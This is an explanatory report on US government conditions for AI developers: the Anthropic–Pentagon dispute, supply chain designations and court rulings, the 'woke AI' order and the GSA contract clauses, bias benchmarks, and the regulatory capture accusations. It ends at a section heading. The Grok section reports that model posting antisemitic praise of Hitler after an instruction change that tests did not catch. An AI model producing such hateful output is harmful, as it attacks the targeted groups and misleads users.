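# Political conditions on US government support for AI developers, and the Trump administration's conflict with Anthropic

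## What can the US government give AI developers, and what can it take away?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since January 2025, the administration of President Donald Trump has treated their success as a national interest. It has bought their products, fought state laws that would regulate them and promoted their technology abroad, but it has also attached conditions to that help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The administration responded in February 2026. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

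Patronage means benefits that a government can grant or withhold at its discretion, such as contracts, permits, policy support and public endorsement. An inventor who meets the legal test for a patent is entitled to one whatever officials think of her politics, but no company has a comparable right to a Pentagon contract.

Anthropic is also a safety-minded developer, meaning one that publicly supports binding AI rules or refuses some uses of its models on safety grounds. The label describes a company's stated position and doesn't imply that its conduct matches.

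### The benefits and the offices that control them

Many government offices award contracts. Each agency buys for itself, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates deals for the whole government, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, writes the guidance that buyers follow. The Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, has its own Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In July 2025, that office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. In August 2025, Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

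Classified work also requires a security clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The GSA and the Pentagon separately approve cloud services for sensitive but unclassified data, and they approved Claude at the highest level in June 2025. Because these approvals are slow to get, they are valuable to companies that have them, and a company that loses one cannot quickly regain it.

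The Commerce Department controls permission to export, including licenses for advanced chips. In July 2025 Trump added active help for exporters through the American AI Exports Program, which TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* describes as a way to spread "full-stack" American AI (chips, models and software together) around the world. The administration planned for Commerce to choose among groups of companies proposing such packages, and for the State Department, the Export-Import Bank and other bodies to help the winners close deals. A president can also intervene personally, as Trump did when he agreed to let Saudi Arabia buy advanced chips.

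Help against state laws has a more complicated history. Congress can pass a law that overrides state AI laws, which is called preemption, but it has so far declined. The Senate rejected a pause on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and an attempt to put similar language into a defense bill failed that December, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* recounts. Trump then acted alone. His executive order of December 11, 2025, printed as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), divides the work among four offices:

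- The Justice Department sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists the state laws it considers onerous, and makes the states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal law against deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

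Permits for data centers come from whichever agency oversees the land, water or air involved. The administration has looked for ways to exempt data centers from full environmental review, and another order in July 2025 opened federal land to them. Diplomatic backing comes mainly from the State and Commerce Departments, which can argue against strict AI rules in bodies such as the United Nations and the G7.

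The government can give a contract, a clearance or an export license to one developer and deny it to another. But if the government gets a state AI law struck down in court, every developer is free of it, including any that officials dislike. Help with permits can be selective or general, since a site on federal land goes to one company, while a general exemption from environmental review helps everyone who builds.

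### Why backing can shield a company from critics

American officials describe AI as a race that the country has to win against China. In his opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called unchallenged technological dominance "a national security imperative". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called victory "non-negotiable" in the White House's press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters at the signing of the December order that the race was "pass/fail versus China". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, also read the plan as treating AI dominance as a foundation of national security.

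If the US is in an AI race that private companies are running on its behalf, then whatever slows those companies down also sets the country back. Trump concluded in the December order that, to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A state legislator who wants to require safety tests must now answer a national security argument as well as the companies' lobbyists. Officials also gain a stake in the companies' success, because they have promised to win a race that only the companies can win for them.

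The argument about winning the AI race gives officials a reason to protect the industry, or enough of it to win, but much less reason to protect any one company when several can do the job. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives in February 2026 that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. Officials can even use the race as a reason to act against a company, by arguing that winning requires a military with unrestricted use of the best models and that a developer that restricts its models is therefore an obstacle.

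Being indispensable to the government can also be risky. At the same meeting, Hegseth warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential.

### Support and conditions in the AI Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), mostly offers developers support, but also sets conditions on it. The support includes the export packages, the faster permits and the diplomatic effort. It also includes a review of FTC investigations begun under President Joe Biden, to make sure they do not "unduly burden" AI innovation. Agencies were to give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit from them, which would make the government a very large customer for any developer that qualified to sell to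 it.

In a single recommendation, the plan says the government should give contracts for frontier language models only to companies that keep their systems objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". Read literally, this condition covers everything a developer makes, including products it never sells to the government. The executive order that Trump signed the same day is narrower and covers only the models that agencies buy. The plan also promises to free subsidies for chip factories from "sweeping ideological agendas". Its drafters evidently saw no tension between the two passages, since they regard neutrality as the absence of an agenda. A developer that has to satisfy a federal buyer's idea of neutrality may find it harder to tell the two apart.

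The plan includes safety work. AGORA's copy has sections on research into how models work internally, on defenses against biological weapons, and on tests of frontier models for national security risks, which the government would run with the developers. The drafters also allowed that states may pass "prudent" AI laws. They did not ask developers to give up their own limits on military use or to stay out of politics, conditions that appeared later.

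### Three kinds of condition

Some conditions apply to a model's output. In his order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. As an example of failure, he cited an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy.

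Other conditions concern what the government may do with a model. A developer's usage policy is its contractual list of things that customers may not do. An any-lawful-use term lets the government use the model for any lawful purpose despite that list. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a term. For example, if a usage policy forbids the mass surveillance of Americans, an any-lawful-use term would leave only the law to prevent it.

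The remaining conditions concern a company's political behavior. They are much harder to establish because no order or contract sets them out, so they have to be inferred from what officials objected to. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reported that in October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation. Regulatory capture is when a company or industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example by burdening competitors. In 2026, the Pentagon defended its measures against Anthropic partly by citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

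The government argues that this conduct is a security matter because it affects whether the government can trust Anthropic's models. Anthropic argues that officials punished it for protected speech, which lawyers call First Amendment retaliation. Two federal courts have ruled on that claim, and they disagree.

### What the government can take away

The government, like any buyer, can stop buying from an AI developer. A judge blocked the measures against Anthropic in March 2026, but her order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from moving to other providers (Lin, 2026).

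A supply chain risk designation does far more damage than a lost contract because it can also restrict a supplier's business with other private companies. It is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it lets the government exclude the supplier. After designating Anthropic, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company and barred its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of one of the lawsuits, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

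The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the difference between them explains much of the later confusion over who won in court:

- Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) is the narrower one and covers military procurement. A district court in California set aside the designation under it in August 2026.
- Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) is broader and belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under it in September 2026, in the decision covered by Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

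Between the two rulings, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, announced that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He could still say this because the designation under section 4713 had stayed in force throughout.

### Main events, July 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
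| July 2025 | The Pentagon gives Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan; Trump signs the order against "woke AI" |
| October 14, 2025 | Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws |
| January 9, 2026 | Hegseth requires any-lawful-use terms in Pentagon AI contracts |
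| February 24, 2026 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the term |
| February 27, 2026 | Trump orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; OpenAI soon makes its own deal with the Pentagon |
| March 4, 2026 | The Pentagon formally notifies Anthropic that it is a supply chain risk |
| March 9, 2026 | Anthropic sues in two federal courts |
| March 26, 2026 | The California court temporarily blocks the measures before it |
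| April 8, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the section 4713 designation |
| June 2026 | The government restricts Anthropic's newest models; relations later improve |
| August 27, 2026 | The California court rules for Anthropic and sets aside the section 3252 designation |
| September 25, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation |
| October 13, 2026 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
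| Late November 2026 | The request is still pending |

The last entry could change the legal situation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### A hypothesis and four predictions

One possible reading of these events is that government backing protects only the developers that conform to the government's terms. The main alternative is that the government, a large customer, dropped a seller that would not sell what it wanted, and the insults were incidental. Both readings are consistent with Anthropic losing its Pentagon contracts, but the first makes four predictions that can better distinguish between them.

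1. Developers that refuse the government's terms lose benefits. The loss should extend beyond the deal in dispute, to other agencies, other contractors or unrelated favors. A developer that refused a term and lost only the contract containing it would count against the hypothesis, and one that refused and lost nothing would count heavily against it.

2. Officials spare the developers that conform. Lawsuits, investigations or public denunciations aimed at a company that had accepted the terms would count against this. Quiet proves less than one might think, because a company that never crosses the government gives it little occasion to attack.

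3. A developer that refuses and later gives way gets its benefits back. The prediction fails if the company concedes and stays excluded. It also fails if the company recovers its position without conceding anything, which would suggest that officials wanted the technology more than the obedience.

4. The government withholds the main benefits from refusers, so that only conformers enjoy them. The evidence against would be a refuser that went on receiving the most valuable kinds of help. Here the distinction between a contract and a victory over a state law becomes important. If relief from state regulation is worth more to a frontier developer than a $200 million agreement, then the government's largest gift is one that it cannot keep from Anthropic.

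## What does the order against "woke AI" require of companies that sell to the government?

Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025, gives instructions to federal agencies, not to AI companies. Agencies may buy only language models that satisfy the two Unbiased AI Principles, so the order affects companies through their contracts with agencies. Officials have since turned the order into purchasing instructions and then into a standard contract clause, which leaves out much of the order's ideological language.

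### What the order asks for

Trump began the order with examples of what he wanted to stop. Besides the image model that altered the Pope and the Vikings, he cited a model that would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races, and another that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. He named no companies, but the Pope and Vikings example matches Google's Gemini, whose image generator Google restricted in February 2024 after similar complaints.

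All of these are complaints from the political right. The only ideology the order names as an example is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it also describes broadly. The description includes distorting facts about race or sex, which few buyers would want, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model would have to incorporate the concept of unconscious bias to summarize research on it accurately.

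The principles themselves are short:

1. Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
2. Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs.

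The neutrality principle has an exception for judgments that the user asked for or can readily see. If a congressional aide asks for a speech in favor of gun control, the model can write one. Trump also told OMB, the White House budget office, to let vendors comply by being open about a model's judgments, for example by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. A developer with a strong editorial line could therefore satisfy much of the neutrality principle by publishing that line, but the truth-seeking principle has no such exception.

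If a vendor loses its contract because it breached the terms and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, it must pay the decommissioning costs, which are the expense of removing its model from the agency's systems. These costs might be small for a chatbot on one office's website, but they could exceed the vendor's profit on the deal if the agency has built the model into its case files.

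### What the budget office told agencies to do

Trump gave OMB 120 days to write guidance. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. The memo repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". Vought told agencies to collect documents from vendors and judge compliance from those, rather than requiring models to reach a set score.

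Whenever an agency invites offers for a language model, it must request at least these items:

- the acceptable use policy, which is another name for the developer's usage policy
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an inbox

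Most large developers already publish nearly all of this. The list includes the usage policy, so in December 2025 the White House was treating such policies as ordinary paperwork. Within a month, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write contracts that override them.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for what Vought calls enhanced transparency, which he suggested agencies might want for models that deal with the public. The agency can request the system prompt, a description of what the safety filters block, and the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask which training took place abroad, and whether anyone modified the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. That includes state governments, so a developer that had adjusted its model for a state AI law would have to tell the buyer. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding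 model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where possible.

He also told agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. The label makes it easier to end a contract for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It may also matter under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly make false statements material to payment. A vendor that exaggerated its bias test results could then owe much more than decommissioning costs.

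The duty is weaker for existing contracts. Agencies should add the new terms where practicable, and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend the contract. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures and give their employees a way to report violations.

The memo does not apply to national security systems, which include much of the Pentagon's most sensitive use of AI, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow it there where practicable. Its requirements also do not automatically apply to image generators or to models that agencies build themselves, even though two of Trump's own examples concerned images. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it, but the order has no expiry date.

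### A worked example

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants a chatbot for its public website, and a software company offers one built on another developer's model. The companies and figures are invented, but the steps follow the memo.

The software company collects the usage policy and the model card from the developer, writes its own user guide and sets up an inbox for complaints. Since the chatbot will answer the public, the agency also asks for the enhanced disclosures. The software company hands over its system prompt and describes a filter that it added to block abusive messages. It has to ask the developer for the bias test results. Vought told agencies to take into account how much a reseller can find out, but the reseller could still lose the sale if the developer won't share its results.

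The agency accepts the offer and signs a $2 million order in which the disclosures and the principles are material terms. Six months later, an employee reports that the chatbot adds a paragraph about systemic racism when people ask how to appeal a decision. Nobody asked for the paragraph, and the system prompt doesn't mention it. The agency notifies the vendor, which finds that a document in the chatbot's reference library caused the problem and removes it, and the contract continues.

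If the vendor had refused, the agency could have ended the contract and charged the vendor for decommissioning. A later GSA clause caps that charge at 25% of the affected order, which here would be $500,000. This example is easy to judge because the paragraph was irrelevant to the question. If someone had asked why approval rates differ between racial groups, the agency and the vendor might have disagreed about whether the same paragraph was ideology or an honest part of the answer.

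### How the contract clause changed

The GSA turned the guidance into contract language and published its first draft on March 6, 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have prohibited the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's or developer's "discretionary policies". Neither provision appears in Executive Order 14319 or in Vought's memo. Both resemble the any-lawful-use term that the Pentagon was then demanding from Anthropic. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* introduced the draft to contractors as a follow-up to the government's "very public breakup" with that company.

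The GSA specified that the bar on refusals did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would apparently have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked questions about, say, surveillance methods, but would not have had to change a model that refused such questions because of its training.

The March draft restored DEI as the named example of dogma. Its neutrality requirement was harsher than the order's in one respect, because it omitted the exception for judgments that the user requested or could see. Taken literally, the draft did not allow a developer to comply by disclosure.

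Contractors objected, and the GSA published a revision on June 17 with a request for comments. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Jenner & Block lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explained that the revision dropped both the any-lawful-use license and the bar on refusals. The new license covered only the purposes in the contract, and only features that the vendor sold commercially. An agency that bought a model to summarize public comments would have no license under that contract to use it for investigations.

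The neutrality duty became stricter, however. In March a contractor had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its system followed the principles, but the June revision required it to ensure compliance outright. Pullin and colleagues warned that a reseller could no longer excuse a breach by pointing to the developer's commercial practices. But the revision also added protections for a vendor accused of bias. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the government would have to give specific written notice, explain the basis for its finding and give the vendor time to fix the problem before it could charge decommissioning costs.

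The GSA received more than 75 comments on the rule. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's system does, and asked the agency to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, said such firms could not generally "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). These companies had a commercial interest in lighter duties, but the practical problem was real. A reseller can change a system prompt, but it usually can't retrain the model or see its training data.

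The GSA relaxed much of this in the version it released at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritizes accuracy and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty. Her account does not mention a return of the any-lawful-use license or the bar on refusals.

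| Provision | March draft | June revision | Version in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truth-seeking and neutrality | Ensure truth-seeking and neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| DEI named as a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Suspension of a model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
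| Decommissioning costs after termination | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

The GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026, but it isn't yet a permanent regulation. The GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations without first going through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately in new contracts and, at their discretion, add it to existing ones. The GSA also scheduled it for inclusion on November 6 in its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but has given no dates for it.

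Where the GSA's milder clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service and company policies. The government can still test automatically for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and vendors must still supply documents about the Unbiased AI Principles on request. Because Trump has not changed the order, agencies must still require compliance with both principles, so an agency that uses the GSA's wording may have to add its own neutrality term. In an interview for Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and took it as evidence of how unworkable they were.

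### Can anyone measure neutrality?

An agency that ends a contract over bias needs a way to show the bias exists. Vought suggested looking at how a model handles pairs of prompts on political topics. Anthropic had published a test of this kind in November 2025, a month before his memo. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In each pair, one prompt asked for help from a left-leaning position and the other asked for the same help from a right-leaning one. For example, a pair might ask for essays defending each party's approach to health care. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and willing to help.

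By that measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs and xAI's Grok 4 in 96%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main judge, which is a reason for caution, though its models did not score highest. It published the prompts so that others could repeat the test, and acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

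OpenAI had taken another approach in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions of each question ranging from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative. A grading model checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and declining to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

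The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. That is a share of all replies, and most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes, homework or code. An agency that wants a chatbot to explain immigration rules needs to know the rate among political answers, which could be higher.

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), independent researchers Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Democrats perceived it less strongly. Respondents saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

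This is better evidence for the administration's complaint than anything in the order itself. The developers' tests don't refute it, because they measure different things. A model can help both parties equally well with their essays and still sound left-leaning when someone asks an open question about taxes. All of these results come from 2025 models that developers have since replaced, so they are more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about what agencies can buy now.

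None of the methods fully measures neutrality. Perception tests record what people think of an answer, and people can be wrong about the facts. Paired prompts reward symmetrical answers, which are appropriate when the question is which party has the better health policy. They are not appropriate when the question is whether vaccines cause autism, because the truth-seeking principle requires one answer. An agency could reasonably test for narrower faults, such as volunteering opinions or refusing one of two matched requests. It could set a threshold and publish it. Vought did neither, and under the March draft the GSA would have kept its benchmarks secret. The June revision required the GSA to disclose them only when it used them to justify action against a vendor.

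### Is "neutral" a political judgment?

Many critics object to the neutrality standard itself, because someone has to decide which questions are contested and where the middle lies. American politicians, for example, disagree far more than climate scientists do about whether human activity is warming the climate. A model that takes a middle position between the politicians misrepresents the science, but some officials will consider a model partisan if it follows the scientists. Trump also took a side in some of these disputes in the order. It lists systemic racism among the concepts of a "destructive" ideology, although sociologists, judges and voters are still arguing about that concept.

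Fisher and colleagues (2025), a group of computer and social scientists, accept much of this objection in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It*. They argue that no model can be fully neutral but that developers can get closer, for example by presenting several reasonable views or by being open about a model's leanings. The order's allowance for disclosed judgments fits that advice rather well, but the GSA dropped the allowance in March.

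The government replies that it is acting only as a buyer, and that any buyer sets specifications. Trump wrote in the order that Washington should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. On this view, an agency can ask for a chatbot that doesn't express opinions, just as it can require its contractors to write letters in plain English without proving that plain English is the one correct style. A developer that dislikes the specification can still sell to other customers.

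I̶t is a good reply as far as the product goes.

It is weaker when the specification is too vague for a vendor to tell in advance whether it has complied, since officials can then use the specification against a company they dislike for other reasons. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared it could become a code for refusing to work with someone. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause still left some opportunity for "political weaponization", but less than the drafts had.

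The reply also assumes that a developer can make a separate product for the government. A system prompt can change how a model answers federal employees without affecting anyone else. But developers train a general-purpose model once and sell it to everybody, so if an agency objected to something that only retraining could fix, its specification would also shape what the public gets. The Constitution limits the conditions that the government may attach to a contract. The courts that heard Anthropic's cases were considering other measures, so they did not have to decide whether this order stays within those limits.

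### Enforcement and the case of Grok

No vendor is publicly known to have lost a contract for violating the Unbiased AI Principles. In early October 2026, a week after the GSA released the final clause, lawyers and advocates who had fought over its wording were still discussing how agencies might use it, and none of those Will quoted named a company that an agency had cut off. The measures against Anthropic relied on a presidential directive and supply chain laws, not on the order's procedure of notice, correction and termination. On October 27, eight days after the clause took effect, the GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, offering agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

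Agencies may have terminated contracts quietly, and they have had the contract terms for less than a year. But without a known case, one can't yet show that officials enforce the order selectively. The closest thing to a test is how they treated Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on Musk's social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a change to the instructions the bot received on X, not the underlying model. Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it gave Anthropic. Trump signed his order nine days later and did not mention Grok's posts, the most notorious recent example of an AI model expressing an ideology.

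The civilian side of the government was more hesitant. Wired reported in August 2025 that the GSA had dropped xAI from a planned round of agreements after the posts, and later that the White House had told the agency to put Grok back. A coalition of advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked OMB to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that it failed the administration's own standard. On September 25 the GSA announced that agencies could buy 18 months of access to Grok for 42 cents each.

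None of this broke the order. The posts came before it, and agencies did not have to put its terms into contracts until Vought issued his memo in December. xAI had also withdrawn the faulty instructions within a day, and the order gives vendors a chance to fix problems. But the White House pressed the GSA to restore xAI within two months, so officials apparently did not consider even a serious failure of neutrality disqualifying when they wanted the product or favored the supplier.

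Grok's case also shows a weakness in testing. Four months after the posts, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's paired prompts. A high score does not rule out such posts. A small change to a model's instructions can produce behavior that a test of the ordinary model would never find, so an agency that relied on a vendor's published scores would have had no warning of it.

The xAI agreement runs until March 2027. Vought's memo calls for agencies to add the neutrality terms before exercising any option to extend it.

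## Is Anthropic's support for AI rules an attempt at regulatory capture, as White House officials said?

The order against "woke AI" does not address developers' views on regulation. White House officials attacked Anthropic over its views on regulation in October 2025, after Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, published a speech about his fear of the technology he helps to build.

### The exchange of October 2025

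Clark gave the speech at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and printed it in his newsletter on October 13 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures. He called himself an optimist about how far AI would go but also "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors.

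His proposals were milder than his imagery. He wanted AI companies to listen to labor groups and religious leaders, and the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But he also expected a crisis, and remarked that a crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit one.

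David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", which is a claim about its influence rather than its motive.

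Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held a slightly different view in others. He compared transparency rules to food and medicine labels, and argued that simple rules now could prevent harsh, reactive ones like those he thought had held back nuclear power.

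Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who helped write the AI Action Plan, then accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to sneak in laws for the whole country. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". His venture capital firm has invested in the company, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Elon Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's post.

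Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. When Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had fueled federal scrutiny of the company, he replied that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which did not name Sacks. He listed the company's government contracts, its praise for the Action Plan and a good conversation he had with Trump at an energy summit. He described the dispute as a disagreement over a single proposed amendment, and added that Anthropic had long preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. That December he went to Washington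 to see administration officials and senators. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, described the visit as an attempt to repair relations.

Sacks had left his job as AI czar by June 2026, when *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) was published. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises Trump but runs no agency. He still has influence, and in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the network that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

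### The earlier grievances

Lee observed that frustration with Anthropic had been building for months by the time Sacks posted. Much of it went back to the spring of 2025, when Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. Amodei opposed the moratorium in a newspaper op-ed that June. The news report *In 10 years, all bets are off* quotes him as being "sympathetic" to the worry about inconsistent state laws but calling the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Instead, he asked Congress and the White House to require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices.

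Nearly every senator of both parties voted against the moratorium, which weakens Sacks's claim about influence, since a single AI company is unlikely to have persuaded them all. Anthropic was one of many opponents, including a bipartisan group of state attorneys general. Most of the AI bills then before state legislatures also had little to do with frontier safety and dealt with matters such as deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots for children.

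California's SB 53 is better evidence for Sacks's claim, because Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed. OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with" the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025, two weeks before Sacks's post.

A separate complaint was that Anthropic had turned down requests from federal law enforcement to use Claude for purposes including domestic surveillance, according to a Semafor report recounted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. The same kind of refusal later started Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

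The remaining grievances were about political loyalty. Amodei had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and he was absent from a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025. Critics also pointed to the former Biden officials on Anthropic's staff and to the company's links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that included several of the company's early backers. Amodei replied that every major AI company hires from both parties, and that former senior Trump officials sat on Anthropic's advisory council.

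These facts may explain why officials disliked Anthropic, but they are poor evidence of regulatory capture, because a company that hopes to profit from regulation needs good relations with the officials who will write and enforce it.

### What the theory of capture predicts

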